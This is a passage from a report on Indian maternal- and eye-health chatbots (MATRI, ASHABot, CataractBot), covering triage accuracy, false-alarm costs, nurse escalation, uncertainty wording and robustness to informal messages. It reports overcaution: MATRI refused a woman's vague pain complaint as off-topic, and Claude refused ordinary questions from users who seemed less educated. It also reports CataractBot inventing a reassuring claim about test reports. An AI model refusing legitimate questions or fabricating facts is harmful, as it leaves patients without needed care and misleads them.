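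Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and a newer model would probably make fewer reading errors, such as the one about the baby's lungs. But it would not have helped the woman with high blood pressure, because the error was in the rule. Noora does not yet know whether TRACE improves patients' health and plans a randomized trial of the whole WhatsApp service.

### MATRI: fixed replies and a second check

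MATRI runs on a WhatsApp service that sends women weekly messages about their pregnancy in English, Hindi or Assamese. MATRI answers questions about everyday matters such as diet and urges women with worrying symptoms to seek care, but it does not diagnose or prescribe. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) say in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* that many of its users have low health literacy and may not know what counts as an emergency.

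MATRI can treat a message as an immediate emergency, as a reason to see a doctor the same day or as an ordinary question. It starts by looking for signs of the woman's stage, such as a week of pregnancy or a newborn's age, because the same symptom can call for different responses. A severe headache with changes in vision is an immediate emergency in pregnancy but a same-day matter after birth. (The lower rating carries some risk, since pre-eclampsia can also begin after the birth.)

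MATRI then searches the message for phrases such as "heavy bleeding" or "can't breathe". If it finds none, it translates the message into English and scores how similar its meaning is to 22 descriptions of emergencies, with a maximum score of 1. It treats a message that scores 0.50 or more as an immediate emergency, and one that scores between 0.30 and 0.50 as a same-day case.

In an immediate emergency, MATRI sends a reply that experts wrote in advance. The reply tells the woman to get emergency care and leaves out other advice that might distract her. MATRI gives a crisis line number to someone who writes about suicide and a domestic-violence helpline number to someone who reports violence at home.

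In the remaining cases, a language model drafts an answer from passages in Indian and World Health Organization guidelines. The model must begin its draft with a label for the level of urgency. If the label is "emergency", the software discards the draft and sends the fixed reply. If it is "same day", the software puts the advice to see a doctor before the drafted answer. This second check gives MATRI another chance to catch an emergency that the woman described in unexpected words.

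In an early round of testing, the fixed replies existed only in English. A woman who wrote in Hindi about heavy bleeding would have received a reply in English, which she might not be able to read. A language model that graded the answers marked them down for this, and Jha and colleagues concluded that the live service needed the replies in each of its languages.

### How many emergencies MATRI caught

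The partners wrote 150 descriptions of patients, each labeled with the correct level of urgency, and the researchers turned them into the kinds of questions that women send. They tested MATRI on 150 messages in each of the three languages. Of these 450 messages, 135 were immediate emergencies, 135 were same-day cases and 180 were ordinary questions. In this table, "escalated" means that MATRI told the woman to seek care immediately or the same day.

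| Language | Immediate emergencies escalated | Same-day cases escalated | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45 of 45 | 37 of 45 | 8 of 60 |
| Hindi | 44 of 45 | 36 of 45 | 7 of 60 |
| Assamese | 42 of 45 | 35 of 45 | 9 of 60 |
| All | 131 of 135 | 108 of 135 | 24 of 180 |

MATRI escalated 97 percent of the immediate emergencies but only 80 percent of the same-day cases, which often involve vaguer symptoms. It did slightly worse in Assamese than in English, though with so few messages the gap could be chance. These figures count a case as escalated even if MATRI gave it the wrong urgency. It rated 14 of the immediate emergencies as same-day cases, which could delay care by hours for a woman who is bleeding heavily. Only 117 of the 135 women with immediate emergencies (87 percent) would have been told to go at once.

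The second check produced 160 of the 263 escalations, and the first layer produced the other 103. Even if all 103 were real emergencies, the first layer alone would have caught only 38 percent of the 270. MATRI's safety therefore depends mostly on a language model labeling its own draft correctly.

This makes the choice of model more important. The tests used GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in late 2023, while the live service uses the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The phrase lists would work the same way with any model, but the 160 later escalations came from GPT-4-Turbo. Gemini may well be better at the task, but it could miss different cases.

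The two services' recall figures are not directly comparable. TRACE's test used real messages, with their misspellings and missing details, while MATRI's began with complete descriptions of patients. The services also define emergencies differently. "Baby moving less than usual" is a same-day case for MATRI and an emergency for TRACE, which has only two urgency levels.

### Why precision falls when emergencies are rare

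MATRI correctly flagged 239 of the 270 emergencies in the test and wrongly flagged 24 of the 180 other messages. Its precision was therefore 91 percent (239 of 263 flagged messages). But 60 percent of the test messages were emergencies, a far higher share than most real services receive.

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 real messages (5 percent) are emergencies and that MATRI makes errors at the same rates as in the test. It catches 88.5 percent of the 50, or about 44. It also wrongly flags 13.3 percent of the other 950, or about 127. Of the 171 women it sends to a doctor, only 44 have an emergency, so precision is 26 percent. The general formula, where *s* is the share of messages that are emergencies, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of other messages that the system wrongly flags, is:

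precision = *sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

| Share of messages that are emergencies | Precision | False alarms per emergency caught |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (the test) | 91% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 62% | 0.6 |
| 5% | 26% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 6% | 15 |

Recall is 88.5 percent in every row, but when ordinary messages far outnumber emergencies, even a modest error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. If a service reports precision without the share of emergencies in its test, a hospital can learn very little about how many healthy women to expect.

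Error rates can also differ between a test and real use. When the researchers ran MATRI on 781 real questions from women in India, it sent an emergency reply to only four, and experts agreed with all four. At the test's error rate, there would have been about 100 false alarms. Most real questions are about matters such as food and are easier to tell apart from emergencies than the test questions were. TRACE's lower flagging rate in daily use is consistent with this. MATRI's actual precision could therefore be much higher than the 26 percent implied by its test results.

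The same 781 questions are less informative about missed emergencies. Women had sent them to an older version of the service that could not answer free-text questions, so someone in danger had little reason to write. The experts also checked all the fixed replies but only a small share of the others. They found that MATRI had treated one woman's vague complaint of pain as off-topic and refused to answer, though she might have been in danger. The partners would rather refuse some reasonable questions than answer a dangerous one wrongly, but her case shows that refusing can also mean missing an emergency.

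### More messages in a live pilot

On February 27, 2026, the service began randomly assigning new users to MATRI or to a simpler chatbot that classifies the intent of each message. Jha and colleagues compared about 15,000 users in each group over their first 14 days. About 21 percent of MATRI users sent at least one substantive message, compared with 20 percent of the others. The MATRI users who wrote sent more messages, so the average across all users was 1.14 with MATRI and 0.73 with the simpler chatbot. With MATRI, 6.4 percent of users sent more than five messages, compared with 3.6 percent with the simpler chatbot.

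Women apparently found MATRI more worth talking to, but the pilot does not show that it was safer. About a third of the messages in both groups mentioned a specific symptom or condition, so longer conversations gave MATRI more emergencies to catch or miss. Heavy use can also be a sign of a problem with the service, as with the PROMPTS users who kept repeating unanswered questions.

The team reviews MATRI's live conversations every week for missed emergencies and needless alarms. These reviews have led to changes in the system, but clinicians do not confirm the risk labels and the team does not estimate an error rate. The pilot therefore has no live figures comparable to the 97 and 80 percent from the test.

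### What a false alarm costs a family

The burden of a false alarm depends on who has to act on it. Developers usually accept false alarms because a missed emergency can kill, which is a sound reason but doesn't account for this difference. In *Referral care for high-risk pregnant women in rural Rajasthan, India* (Dalal, Nagar and colleagues, 2022), one family waited in vain for an ambulance while the woman was in labor, then hired a jeep for 600 rupees, about $8 at the time. Others walked for up to an hour to reach a bus stop or health center. The most common obstacle for the 19 women in the study was that nobody could go with them, often because their husbands worked in a distant city.

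A trip to a clinic costs money even when treatment is free. Food and travel make up almost 30 percent of what families spend on a normal delivery in a public hospital, according to *Understanding out-of-pocket expenditure in India*. A day laborer who takes his wife to a clinic also loses a day's pay.

At 600 rupees a trip, the 127 false alarms in the example above would cost families about 76,000 rupees, or some 1,700 rupees for each emergency caught. That is a very low price for saving a life. But most of the families who pay it do not benefit, and a wasted trip can discourage a woman from making the next one. One woman in Rajasthan twice walked an hour to the bus for treatment of her anemia. The second time, there was no doctor, and she never went back. Her referral was correct, but a woman who travels that far to hear that nothing is wrong could also decide not to go back.

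Some correct referrals will look like false alarms to the family. When women go to a hospital because of reduced fetal movement, around 70 percent of the pregnancies end normally, according to *Development of a core outcome set (COS)*. An assistant that sends a woman to be checked could tell her this in advance, so that a healthy result does not make her distrust the advice.

*Exploring pathways leading to stillbirths and gaps in postnatal care* (Pathak, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when care is delayed. It is based on interviews with 25 women in a district of Haryana, about 100 kilometers from Delhi. All of them had lost a baby, and 19 had no formal education. Many had put off care because of lost wages, the cost of transport or bad experiences in hospitals. One woman spent a night in severe pain because no one was home to take her to the hospital. Another, after long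 delays and repeated tests in an earlier pregnancy, never went to the hospital during the pregnancy that ended in stillbirth. In 20 of the 25 cases, the baby's condition suggested that it had died during labor, when good care can often prevent a death, though the interviews cannot show that faster care would have saved a particular baby.

If a missed emergency does 50 times as much harm as a needless trip, an assistant should send a woman to a doctor whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. If it does only 10 times as much harm, the threshold rises to 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. A false alarm is a greater burden for a remote family, but a missed emergency is also more dangerous for them because they need longer to reach help once they realize that something is wrong. Distance therefore does not determine which ratio to use.

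Nurses can reduce the burden of false alarms on families. At Noora Health, nurses and doctors review TRACE's alarms, so the roughly 5,100 they rejected took up staff time rather than costing families bus fares and lost wages. MATRI's same-day category can spare a family a midnight jeep ride, but a woman who follows its advice still has to travel before anyone examines her. A service that replies directly could have a nurse phone her first when the danger is unclear, and still tell her to leave at once for symptoms such as heavy bleeding, where even a short wait for the call could be fatal.

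## Saying "I don't know": chatbots for health workers and patients in India

A wrong answer can cause harm even when the question is not an emergency. A community health worker in Rajasthan, worried about accidentally giving babies too much iron syrup, asked a chatbot what to do. It replied that it did not know, so she asked a clinician, who reassured her that an extra drop or two would do no harm. If the chatbot had guessed, she might not have asked anyone else.

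She was using ASHABot, a WhatsApp assistant that answers only from approved documents and forwards other questions to nurses. CataractBot, a related assistant for eye patients in Bangalore, answers immediately and adds a doctor's verdict later. Both depend on people noticing, understanding and acting on a sign of uncertainty.

### What ASHABot does without an answer

India has nearly a million ASHAs, who each serve about 1,000 people after three to four weeks of initial training. Their supervisors are auxiliary nurse-midwives, who have 18 months of training and each oversee ASHAs in several villages. Microsoft dates the idea for ASHABot to late 2023, when ASHAs were already using WhatsApp and YouTube. Microsoft researchers built the chatbot with Khushi Baby, a nonprofit in Rajasthan. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works and what happened when ASHAs used it.

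An ASHA types or speaks a question to ASHABot in Hindi, or taps one of its suggested follow-up questions. ASHABot searches government guidelines and ASHA handbooks for relevant passages, and GPT-4 uses them to write an answer. Before the launch, Khushi Baby collected 197 questions that ASHAs often ask. ASHABot could not answer 76 of them, so the team added documents on the missing topics.

When its search finds no answer, ASHABot replies "I don't know". If the ASHA spoke her question, the reply includes the transcription so she can check it for errors. ASHABot then sends the question, along with any recording, to several nurse-midwives.

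At least three nurse-midwives must send relevant replies before the ASHA gets an answer. A language model merges replies that are compatible. If they conflict, it uses the version with the most votes, and if there is a tie, the system asks more nurse-midwives. Doctors on the research team decide whether to add the answer to ASHABot's documents for next time.

The model's instructions include an example about how much an ASHA earns for accompanying a woman to a sterilization, and when the money arrives. Four of the five nurse-midwives give the amount as 600 rupees, but they split two to two on whether payment takes one month or two. The correct output is "Consensus not reached", so the ASHA would not learn even the amount. The instructions also tell the model to leave out minority views and conflicts, so the ASHA can't tell an answer with a two-to-one majority from a unanimous one.

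Voting makes answers more reliable if people make different mistakes. If three nurse-midwives each have an 80 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. But people with the same training can share a misconception. One ASHA doubted ASHABot's correct advice to take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach. She thought they should be taken at night after food, and her nurse-midwife wrongly agreed. Asking more nurse-midwives would not help if most of them believed this too.

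### Why few answers came from the nurses

Twenty ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in Salumbar district used ASHABot for 107 days in 2024. The ASHAs sent 1,612 clinical questions, and the chatbot replied "I don't know" to 264 of them (16 percent). The nurse-midwives reached a consensus on only 19 of these, after an average of 59 hours. The ASHAs never received answers to the other 245 through the chatbot.

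ASHABot sent the nurse-midwives 6,915 requests for help, about 460 each, and they agreed to answer 1,491 times. They were not paid, and some thought the questions were too basic. Others worried about leaving a record of what they did not know. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one said. Most ignored the questions they could not answer instead of saying they didn't know. Some questions were too vague, such as one about a dose that did not specify whether the patient was a mother or a newborn, and the nurse-midwives could not ask for details through ASHABot.

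Forwarding urgent questions in this way is unsafe. Ramjee and colleagues describe no faster route for them, so an ASHA with a sick newborn would have had to realize for herself that she should not wait for an answer.

ASHABot was more likely to forward spoken questions to the nurse-midwives instead of answering them, even though speech is supposed to help people who struggle to type. Voice messages made up 27 percent of what ASHAs sent but 38 percent of the forwarded questions. Dialects and background noise caused transcription errors, and in an early test the translation software turned "ASHA" into "hope", its meaning in Hindi.

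### How ASHAs came to trust the chatbot

The researchers interviewed 18 of the ASHAs and 10 of the nurse-midwives, choosing the more active users. These users probably liked ASHABot more than others did, and some may have been polite about it to its makers. Still, they gave reasons why an ASHA might prefer a chatbot to her supervisor.

Supervisors had scolded ASHAs for not knowing basic facts, and some ASHAs were embarrassed to discuss sexual health with a male doctor, so they asked ASHABot instead. One ASHA had accidentally swapped two babies' vaccines in a crowded session. The chatbot told her she could give the missed vaccines the next month, and she stopped worrying. She said she would otherwise have gone back to the babies' homes repeatedly to check on them. Privacy let her ask, but it also meant that a clinician might not hear about the error. After a mistake like this, an assistant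 could answer the question and also ask the health worker to tell a nurse.

Not every ASHA trusted that her questions were private. One typed a question about menstruation, then deleted it because she thought the male field worker who had introduced ASHABot was writing the replies. Another did not ask about domestic violence because she feared that someone could trace the question to her.

The "I don't know" replies increased trust, because ASHAs took them as a sign that the chatbot answered only when it had the facts. The transcriptions helped ASHAs spot misunderstandings, but some saw how often the software got their words wrong and stopped asking important questions by voice. One decided to ask her nurse-midwife about vaccines instead, because a transcription error could lead her to give the wrong vaccine.

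At first, many ASHAs tested ASHABot with questions they could already answer. As it kept getting them right, they checked its answers less often, although they had been warned in training that it could be wrong. They tended to believe ASHABot over a nurse-midwife when the two disagreed, partly because its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry. One ASHA showed two women ASHABot's answer about a contraceptive injection they feared would make them infertile, and both came for the injection the next morning.

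Health workers can't rely on "I don't know" replies to protect them from every wrong answer, because ASHABot gives that reply when it finds no answer in its documents, not when it misreads a passage or when the documents are wrong. In a pilot before the launch, field workers judged 9 of its 299 answers (3 percent) inaccurate. At that rate, about 40 of the 1,348 answers it gave directly in Salumbar would have been wrong, although the team had fixed some of the errors. But the ASHAs reported only two answers that seemed wrong to them, and ASHABot was right both times, so any real errors apparently went unnoticed.

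More ASHAs have since heard of ASHABot under its WhatsApp name, ASHA Saheli ("a female friend of ASHAs"). In *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of 20 ASHAs in rural India, 19 knew of it. Network problems disrupted 4 of the 20 trials of that study's own chatbot, and one ASHA said she and her colleagues could not afford to use WhatsApp to advise people. Khushi Baby covered mobile data costs for ASHAs in Salumbar, so their heavy use of ASHABot may not be typical.

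### CataractBot: an answer now, a doctor's verdict later

ASHABot's software came from CataractBot, which gives patients an answer before an expert has checked it. Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested CataractBot at Sankara Eye Hospital from November 2023 to January 2024 with 55 people: 19 patients, 30 attendants (usually relatives), four doctors and two coordinators who arrange operations.

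A patient sends a question by text or voice in one of five languages. GPT-4 writes an answer from the hospital's documents. The answer arrives after about 12 seconds, marked with a question mark. A doctor sees the question and the answer, or a coordinator does if the question is about something like scheduling. If the doctor approves the answer, a green tick replaces the question mark and the patient gets a notification. If the doctor rejects it, a red cross appears and the patient gets a message to wait. The doctor then writes a short correction, which the model combines with the original answer. The patient receives the new version with a green tick, but the doctor does not see it. If the answer has not been reviewed after three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor.

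On average, patients and attendants waited 2 hours and 43 minutes for a verdict, and nearly every answer got one. The two services differ mainly in how much they ask of their experts:

| | ASHABot | CataractBot |
|---|---|---|
| What experts see | Questions without an answer | Every medical or practical question, with a draft answer |
| What they have to do | Write an answer | Tap "Yes", or write a correction |
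| How many must respond | At least three | One |
| Questions they resolved | 19 of 264 | 309 of 312 |
| Average wait | 59 hours | 2.7 hours |

One doctor said checking an answer took 15 to 20 seconds. The hospital's doctors were also responsible for the patients asking the questions, while the nurse-midwives answered anonymously and got little in return. Each nurse-midwife took 31 hours on average to reply. Requiring a reply from only one of them would have shortened the wait but made the answers less reliable.

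For some questions, even a few hours is too long. One attendant pointed out that the patient needed eye drops every two hours, so an answer about the drops that took longer was useless. A patient with an intermittent connection may also read the first answer, switch off her data to save money and act on the advice before the red cross arrives. Someone who listens to the audio version without looking at the text can easily miss the question mark, so the assistant could include the warning in the recording.

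The symbols seemed easy to understand. One man said his father had worked out the tick without help, and another participant said his trust "only came" when he saw it. But this is weak evidence about people with limited literacy. Only 6 of the 19 patients had left school by tenth grade, most attendants had degrees, and 12 other patients could not take part because they had no smartphone or WhatsApp. Two patients with low literacy wrote to CataractBot as if it were a person, for example telling it when they would leave home for the hospital.

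The red cross may have made the chatbot look less accurate than it was. Experts marked 29 percent of its answers with a cross, and four people said that such corrections made them trust its unverified answers less. But the experts had to judge whether each answer was "accurate and complete", so a correct but incomplete answer also got a cross. About 77 percent of their corrections added missing information, while only 11 percent fixed a factual error. With a different symbol for "correct, with more to add", patients would know whether to stop following the first answer.

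CataractBot also replied "I don't know" 57 times, often because it had no access to the patient's records. One person asked whether the operation would use local or general anesthesia. She accepted that the chatbot could not know, but thought it could have told her that nearly all cataract operations at the hospital use local anesthesia.

In a longer trial, 318 patients and attendants sent 1,992 messages over 24 weeks. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, found that adding experts' corrections to the hospital's documents improved the service. Experts marked 66 percent of answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 85 percent in the last four. Gaps in the documents caused 38 percent of the "I don't know" replies, and questions about a particular patient caused 29 percent. Transcription and translation errors caused some of the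 others.

As with ASHABot, people who used speech got fewer answers. CataractBot replied "I don't know" to 27 percent of spoken questions and 19 percent of those in Indian languages, compared with about 13 percent of all medical and practical questions. Newer speech software would probably narrow the gap. The researchers found invented information in only five replies, but one of them could have been harmful. When a patient wrote just "Reports?", CataractBot replied that the surgical team already had the test reports and would take any precautions needed, although it had no information to support this.

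### The same advice in four voices

Whether people heed a warning or notice an error may also depend on who seems to be speaking. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) tested this with 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan who had never used a chatbot based on a language model. About 13 percent of them had no more than a middle-school education, and a researcher read the instructions aloud.

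The researchers made mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same advice in different voices. Asked when a baby should get the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, all four gave the answer as at birth, or within the first year if the baby missed it. They presented this in different ways:

- The neutral voice gave only the facts.
- The "what peers do" voice added that 84 percent of ASHAs in the block (the local administrative area) give the vaccine at birth.
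- The peer's story attributed the advice to Radhika, an ASHA in the area.
- The health department's voice cited official guidelines.

Each ASHA first saw the chatbots in two pairs and picked the one she preferred in each. She then read four questions with chatbot replies and said whether she would follow the advice. Two questions were about routine matters with a clear answer, such as vaccination dates. The other two were ambiguous because the official advice was hard to follow in practice. In one, a mother wants to give birth in a hospital but her family objects. The correct advice was to keep counseling the family, and the incorrect advice was to stop. About half of all replies were deliberately wrong.

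The researchers measured calibrated trust as follows:

calibrated trust = share of correct advice followed − share of incorrect advice followed

A perfect score is 100 points. A score of zero means that people follow wrong advice as often as right advice, and a negative score means that they follow wrong advice more often. In the ambiguous cases, ASHAs followed 88.9 percent of the health department's correct advice and 7.1 percent of its incorrect advice, so the score is 88.9 − 7.1 = 81.8 points. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

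| Voice | ASHAs who preferred it (of 61) | Clear cases: correct / wrong advice followed | Score | Ambiguous cases: correct / wrong advice followed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 | 9 of 11 / 10 of 18 | 26 | 12 of 14 / 8 of 15 | 32 |
| What peers do | 36 | 13 of 15 / 8 of 14 | 30 | 10 of 14 / 12 of 15 | −9 |
| Peer's story | 53 | 9 of 12 / 18 of 20 | −15 | 15 of 16 / 16 of 16 | −6 |
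| Health department | 11 | 19 of 21 / 1 of 11 | 81 | 16 of 18 / 1 of 14 | 82 |

The ASHAs liked the peer's story best and followed all 16 pieces of wrong advice it gave in ambiguous cases. They liked the health department's voice least and followed only one of its 14. The groups are small, and one more ASHA accepting the department's wrong advice would have doubled the share followed from 7 to 14 percent, but the gap between the two voices is far too large for this to matter much.

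In interviews, ASHAs said the official tone made them think back to their training. "I slowed down and compared. That's how I saw the mistake," one said. The peer's story had the opposite effect. One ASHA read advice that wrongly said a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this, but she assumed the rules had changed because another ASHA from her health center had supposedly given the same advice.

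Tone may be only part of the explanation. When the department's voice gave wrong advice, it also made a false claim about official guidelines, which ASHAs had studied and could check from memory. They had no way to check whether a colleague had stopped counseling a family. If being able to check the claim is what protected them, the official voice would be less useful to patients, who have not studied the guidelines. An official association also does not always make people cautious, since ASHABot's link to the health ministry made ASHAs trust it more. ASHABot's name resembles the friendly voice that led ASHAs to accept wrong advice.

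A single score also hides differences that matter for safety. Someone who follows all of the correct advice and half of the wrong advice scores 50, as does someone who follows half of the correct advice and none of the wrong advice. The balance of good and bad decisions also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 95 of them correct, and ASHAs respond as they did in the ambiguous cases. With the department's voice, they would follow about 84 correct answers and almost no wrong ones. With the peer's story, they would follow about five more correct answers, but also all five wrong ones.

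Wadhwa and colleagues consider it worse for an ASHA to follow wrong advice than to reject correct advice, because if she rejects correct advice she can still rely on her training and her supervisor. This is reasonable for ASHAs, but a pregnant woman alone at home may have no such fallback, and she could die if she ignores correct advice to go to a hospital.

The experiment used single replies in mock-ups, not conversations about real patients. An official voice might lose its effect once ASHAs got used to it, or ASHAs might stop using a chatbot they disliked. The researchers suggest using a peer's voice for learning and an official one for decisions such as doses and referrals. They also suggest following a colleague's story with the guideline, though a real service should not invent the colleague. Neither idea has been tested in a trial.

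### Which words express uncertainty

The four voices sounded equally sure of their advice. Wadhwa and colleagues also recommend that chatbots admit low confidence with phrases such as "I'm not certain about this", but they did not test whether ASHAs would understand these phrases or act on them.

The largest recent study of such signals, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), had 5,151 people read answers to questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Some saw a confidence label or percentage with the answer, others saw sources or wording that matched the confidence level, and a comparison group saw no signal. The signals slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but this effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. People were skeptical of medical answers whichever signal they saw. The experiment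 measured opinions, so it does not show whether any signal helped people reject bad advice.

The same researchers interviewed eight regular chatbot users in the US, all in their teens and twenties, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. If these users read a percentage in so many ways, it is a poor choice for someone who has difficulty with numbers.

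Expressing uncertainty in words can also mislead people, especially in translation. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to judge how confident an AI model sounded in sentences with different hedges (words such as "possibly" that weaken a statement). Hindi and Italian speakers rated the least certain phrases as more confident than speakers of the other languages did. A literal Hindi translation of "this might be safe" could therefore sound more reassuring than the English.

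This finding is preliminary because it includes only seven Hindi speakers. The researchers recruited ten but excluded three whose ratings failed a quality check meant to catch careless answers. One reason for exclusion was rating a very uncertain phrase as fairly confident. The check could also have removed people who really understood the hedges that way, in which case the true difference would be larger.

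An assistant also has to judge its own uncertainty correctly before it can express it. Terranova and colleagues found that models' choice of words matched their accuracy better than the confidence they stated as a number. Models were also better calibrated in English than in the other six languages. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to describe each one using a phrase such as "very likely" or "highly uncertain" from a list. The models usually chose the same phrase for the same prediction, but their choices did not reliably follow the numbers, particularly for uncertainty. Supplying the key figures did not solve the problem. Most of the models were small, but one was GPT-5.4.

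None of these three studies was designed to test people with limited literacy. Warren and colleagues interviewed and surveyed Americans who already used AI, Terranova and colleagues recruited online workers who could read the sentences, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested only models. The Indian studies included people with little schooling but did not compare different ways of expressing uncertainty. The best wording for a woman who cannot read, or who hears the answer over a poor phone line, is still unknown.

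### Naming what is unknown and what to do

The evidence does give reasons to avoid a reply that only hedges. If ASHABot had answered the question about iron syrup with "This is probably safe, but I am not certain," an ASHA might have heard only that it was safe. Even if she noticed the doubt, she would not know what was uncertain or whom to ask. A better reply would specify the missing information and tell her what to do in the meantime.

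The right next step depends on why the assistant has no answer. Here is how a reply might differ from a plain "I don't know" in three situations based on the two services:

| Why there is no answer | A more useful reply |
|---|---|
| The documents do not cover the question | "I have no guidance on extra iron syrup for babies. Do not give any more today. Call the nurse now and tell her how much the baby had." |
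| The answer depends on the patient's records | "Almost all cataract operations here use local anesthesia. I cannot see your records, so ask the coordinator which kind you will have." |
| The software may have misheard | "I heard 'Anna injection'. Did you mean Antara, the contraceptive injection?" |

ASHABot has already given a reply somewhat like the last one. When an ASHA asked about a baby's slow breathing, the software confused *saans* (breath) with *saas* (mother-in-law). The chatbot replied that there might be a translation error and answered the question she had probably meant to ask.

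Clinicians could write the next step for each common gap in advance, as MATRI's experts did for emergencies, so the model does not have to choose the words. The reply should still include whatever the assistant can safely answer. If the assistant responds to every gap with only "ask a nurse", it is deflecting, which is also a risk with offline assistants.

A reply should also make clear how much help the user can expect. In Salumbar, only 7 percent of forwarded questions got an answer through ASHABot, so "I have asked the nurses" can give false reassurance. An ASHA who knew this would be less likely to wait for a reply while a child was ill. A service could measure its response times and tell her when to stop waiting and whom to call instead.

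## When a message is short, misspelled or incomplete

Someone who types with difficulty may send only "fever what to do". An assistant can guess what they mean or ask. Guessing is risky because models can give different advice to people who have the same symptoms but write differently. Asking requires another message, which the user may not be able to afford or send.

### The same symptoms, written differently

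Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, took about 200 patient questions, some from a Reddit medical forum and others from simulated cancer patients. They altered each question in nine ways without changing the medical facts, then gave all the versions to four models: GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. For each answer, they recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage the problem at home.

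Models' answers vary even when the question is the same, so the researchers subtracted this variation. The table shows what remained for five of the changes, in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Advice about home care changed | Patient wrongly moved to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| No capital letters | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 2.3 |
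| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 5.9 |

Dramatic wording did the most harm, so a frightened woman who exaggerates could be more likely to be told she can stay at home. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a test that reported only accuracy would not have revealed the problem. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), the patient's gender and style of language affected models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'.

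When Gourabathina and colleagues had models diagnose simulated patients, typing errors lowered accuracy almost as much when the model questioned the patient over several turns (6.5 points) as when it received the whole case at once (7.0 points). The study used the smaller Llama model both to write the uncertain and dramatic versions and to classify the advice, so some of the apparent changes could be that model's mistakes.

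All four models are now old. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) is the closest test of newer ones, using 17 medical scenarios and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models chose the right level of urgency 70.1 percent of the time when they answered everyday messages freely, compared with 63.6 percent in an exam format that made them pick a letter from A to D and did not let them ask questions. Within the exam format, the models did not do significantly worse with everyday wording than with clinical wording. This is encouraging, but AI models had written the everyday messages in colloquial English, which is much easier to read than a misspelled text in a mix of Swahili and English.

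The exam format caused some of the errors. For one asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but chose the matching letter only 4 times out of 25. Both Gemini models showed a similar gap, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. MATRI's second check relies on a similar label, so its developers could look for drafts that recommend going to a hospital when the woman's question is labeled routine.

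### Users who seem less educated

A model's accuracy can also depend on clues about who is asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of people with varying levels of schooling and English before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B all did worse for users with little schooling and for non-native speakers. On the science questions, Claude's accuracy fell from 95.6 percent without a biography to 69.3 percent for an Iranian with little schooling, while GPT-4's fell by less than a point.

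Claude also refused to answer 10.9 percent of questions from foreign users with little schooling, compared with 3.6 percent of questions without a biography. For example, it would not tell a user from a Russian village which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on. The biographies were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. But a service that stores user profiles may give a model similar information. The service could pass on only what affects care, such as a due date, and leave out schooling.

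Newer models seem to treat people more evenly. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 low-risk health questions written in 72 versions each, in English and Chinese. The models almost never deflected, and medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. Answers still left out more useful information when the wording suggested low health literacy, but the difference was only 0.12 points on a five-point scale. Informal phrasing alone made almost no difference.

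The choice of model mattered much more. On the same scale, where higher scores mean more is missing, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 2.16 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.95. Xu and colleagues also instructed the models to simplify their language without dropping medical content. This improved Claude's score by about 8 percent but made DeepSeek's slightly worse, so a service would have to test such an instruction on its own model. The questions excluded emergencies, so the study does not show whether a woman who describes a danger sign vaguely gets the same advice as one who describes it clearly.

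### Indian languages in Roman letters

In a sample of 3,153 WhatsApp messages about pregnancy and newborns, Khullar and colleagues found that about four in five Hindi messages and almost three in four Telugu messages were in Roman letters. Models had lower F1 scores on messages written this way. The largest loss was 24 points, for one model reading Nepali, while the strongest models lost between 1 and 8 points on average.

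To check that the script was responsible, rather than differences between the people who use it, the researchers translated 453 English health questions into six languages and wrote each translation in both scripts. Scores were still an average of 5.4 points lower when the questions were in Roman letters.

When messages were written in Roman letters instead of native script, four of the strongest models labeled 25.2 percent of non-emergencies "insufficient information," up from 12.8 percent. The share of emergencies they caught fell only slightly, from 66.8 to 65.4 percent. One woman asked in Hindi what she should and shouldn't do in the eighth month. GPT-4o classified her message as too vague, though it had classified similar questions in English and Marathi as routine.

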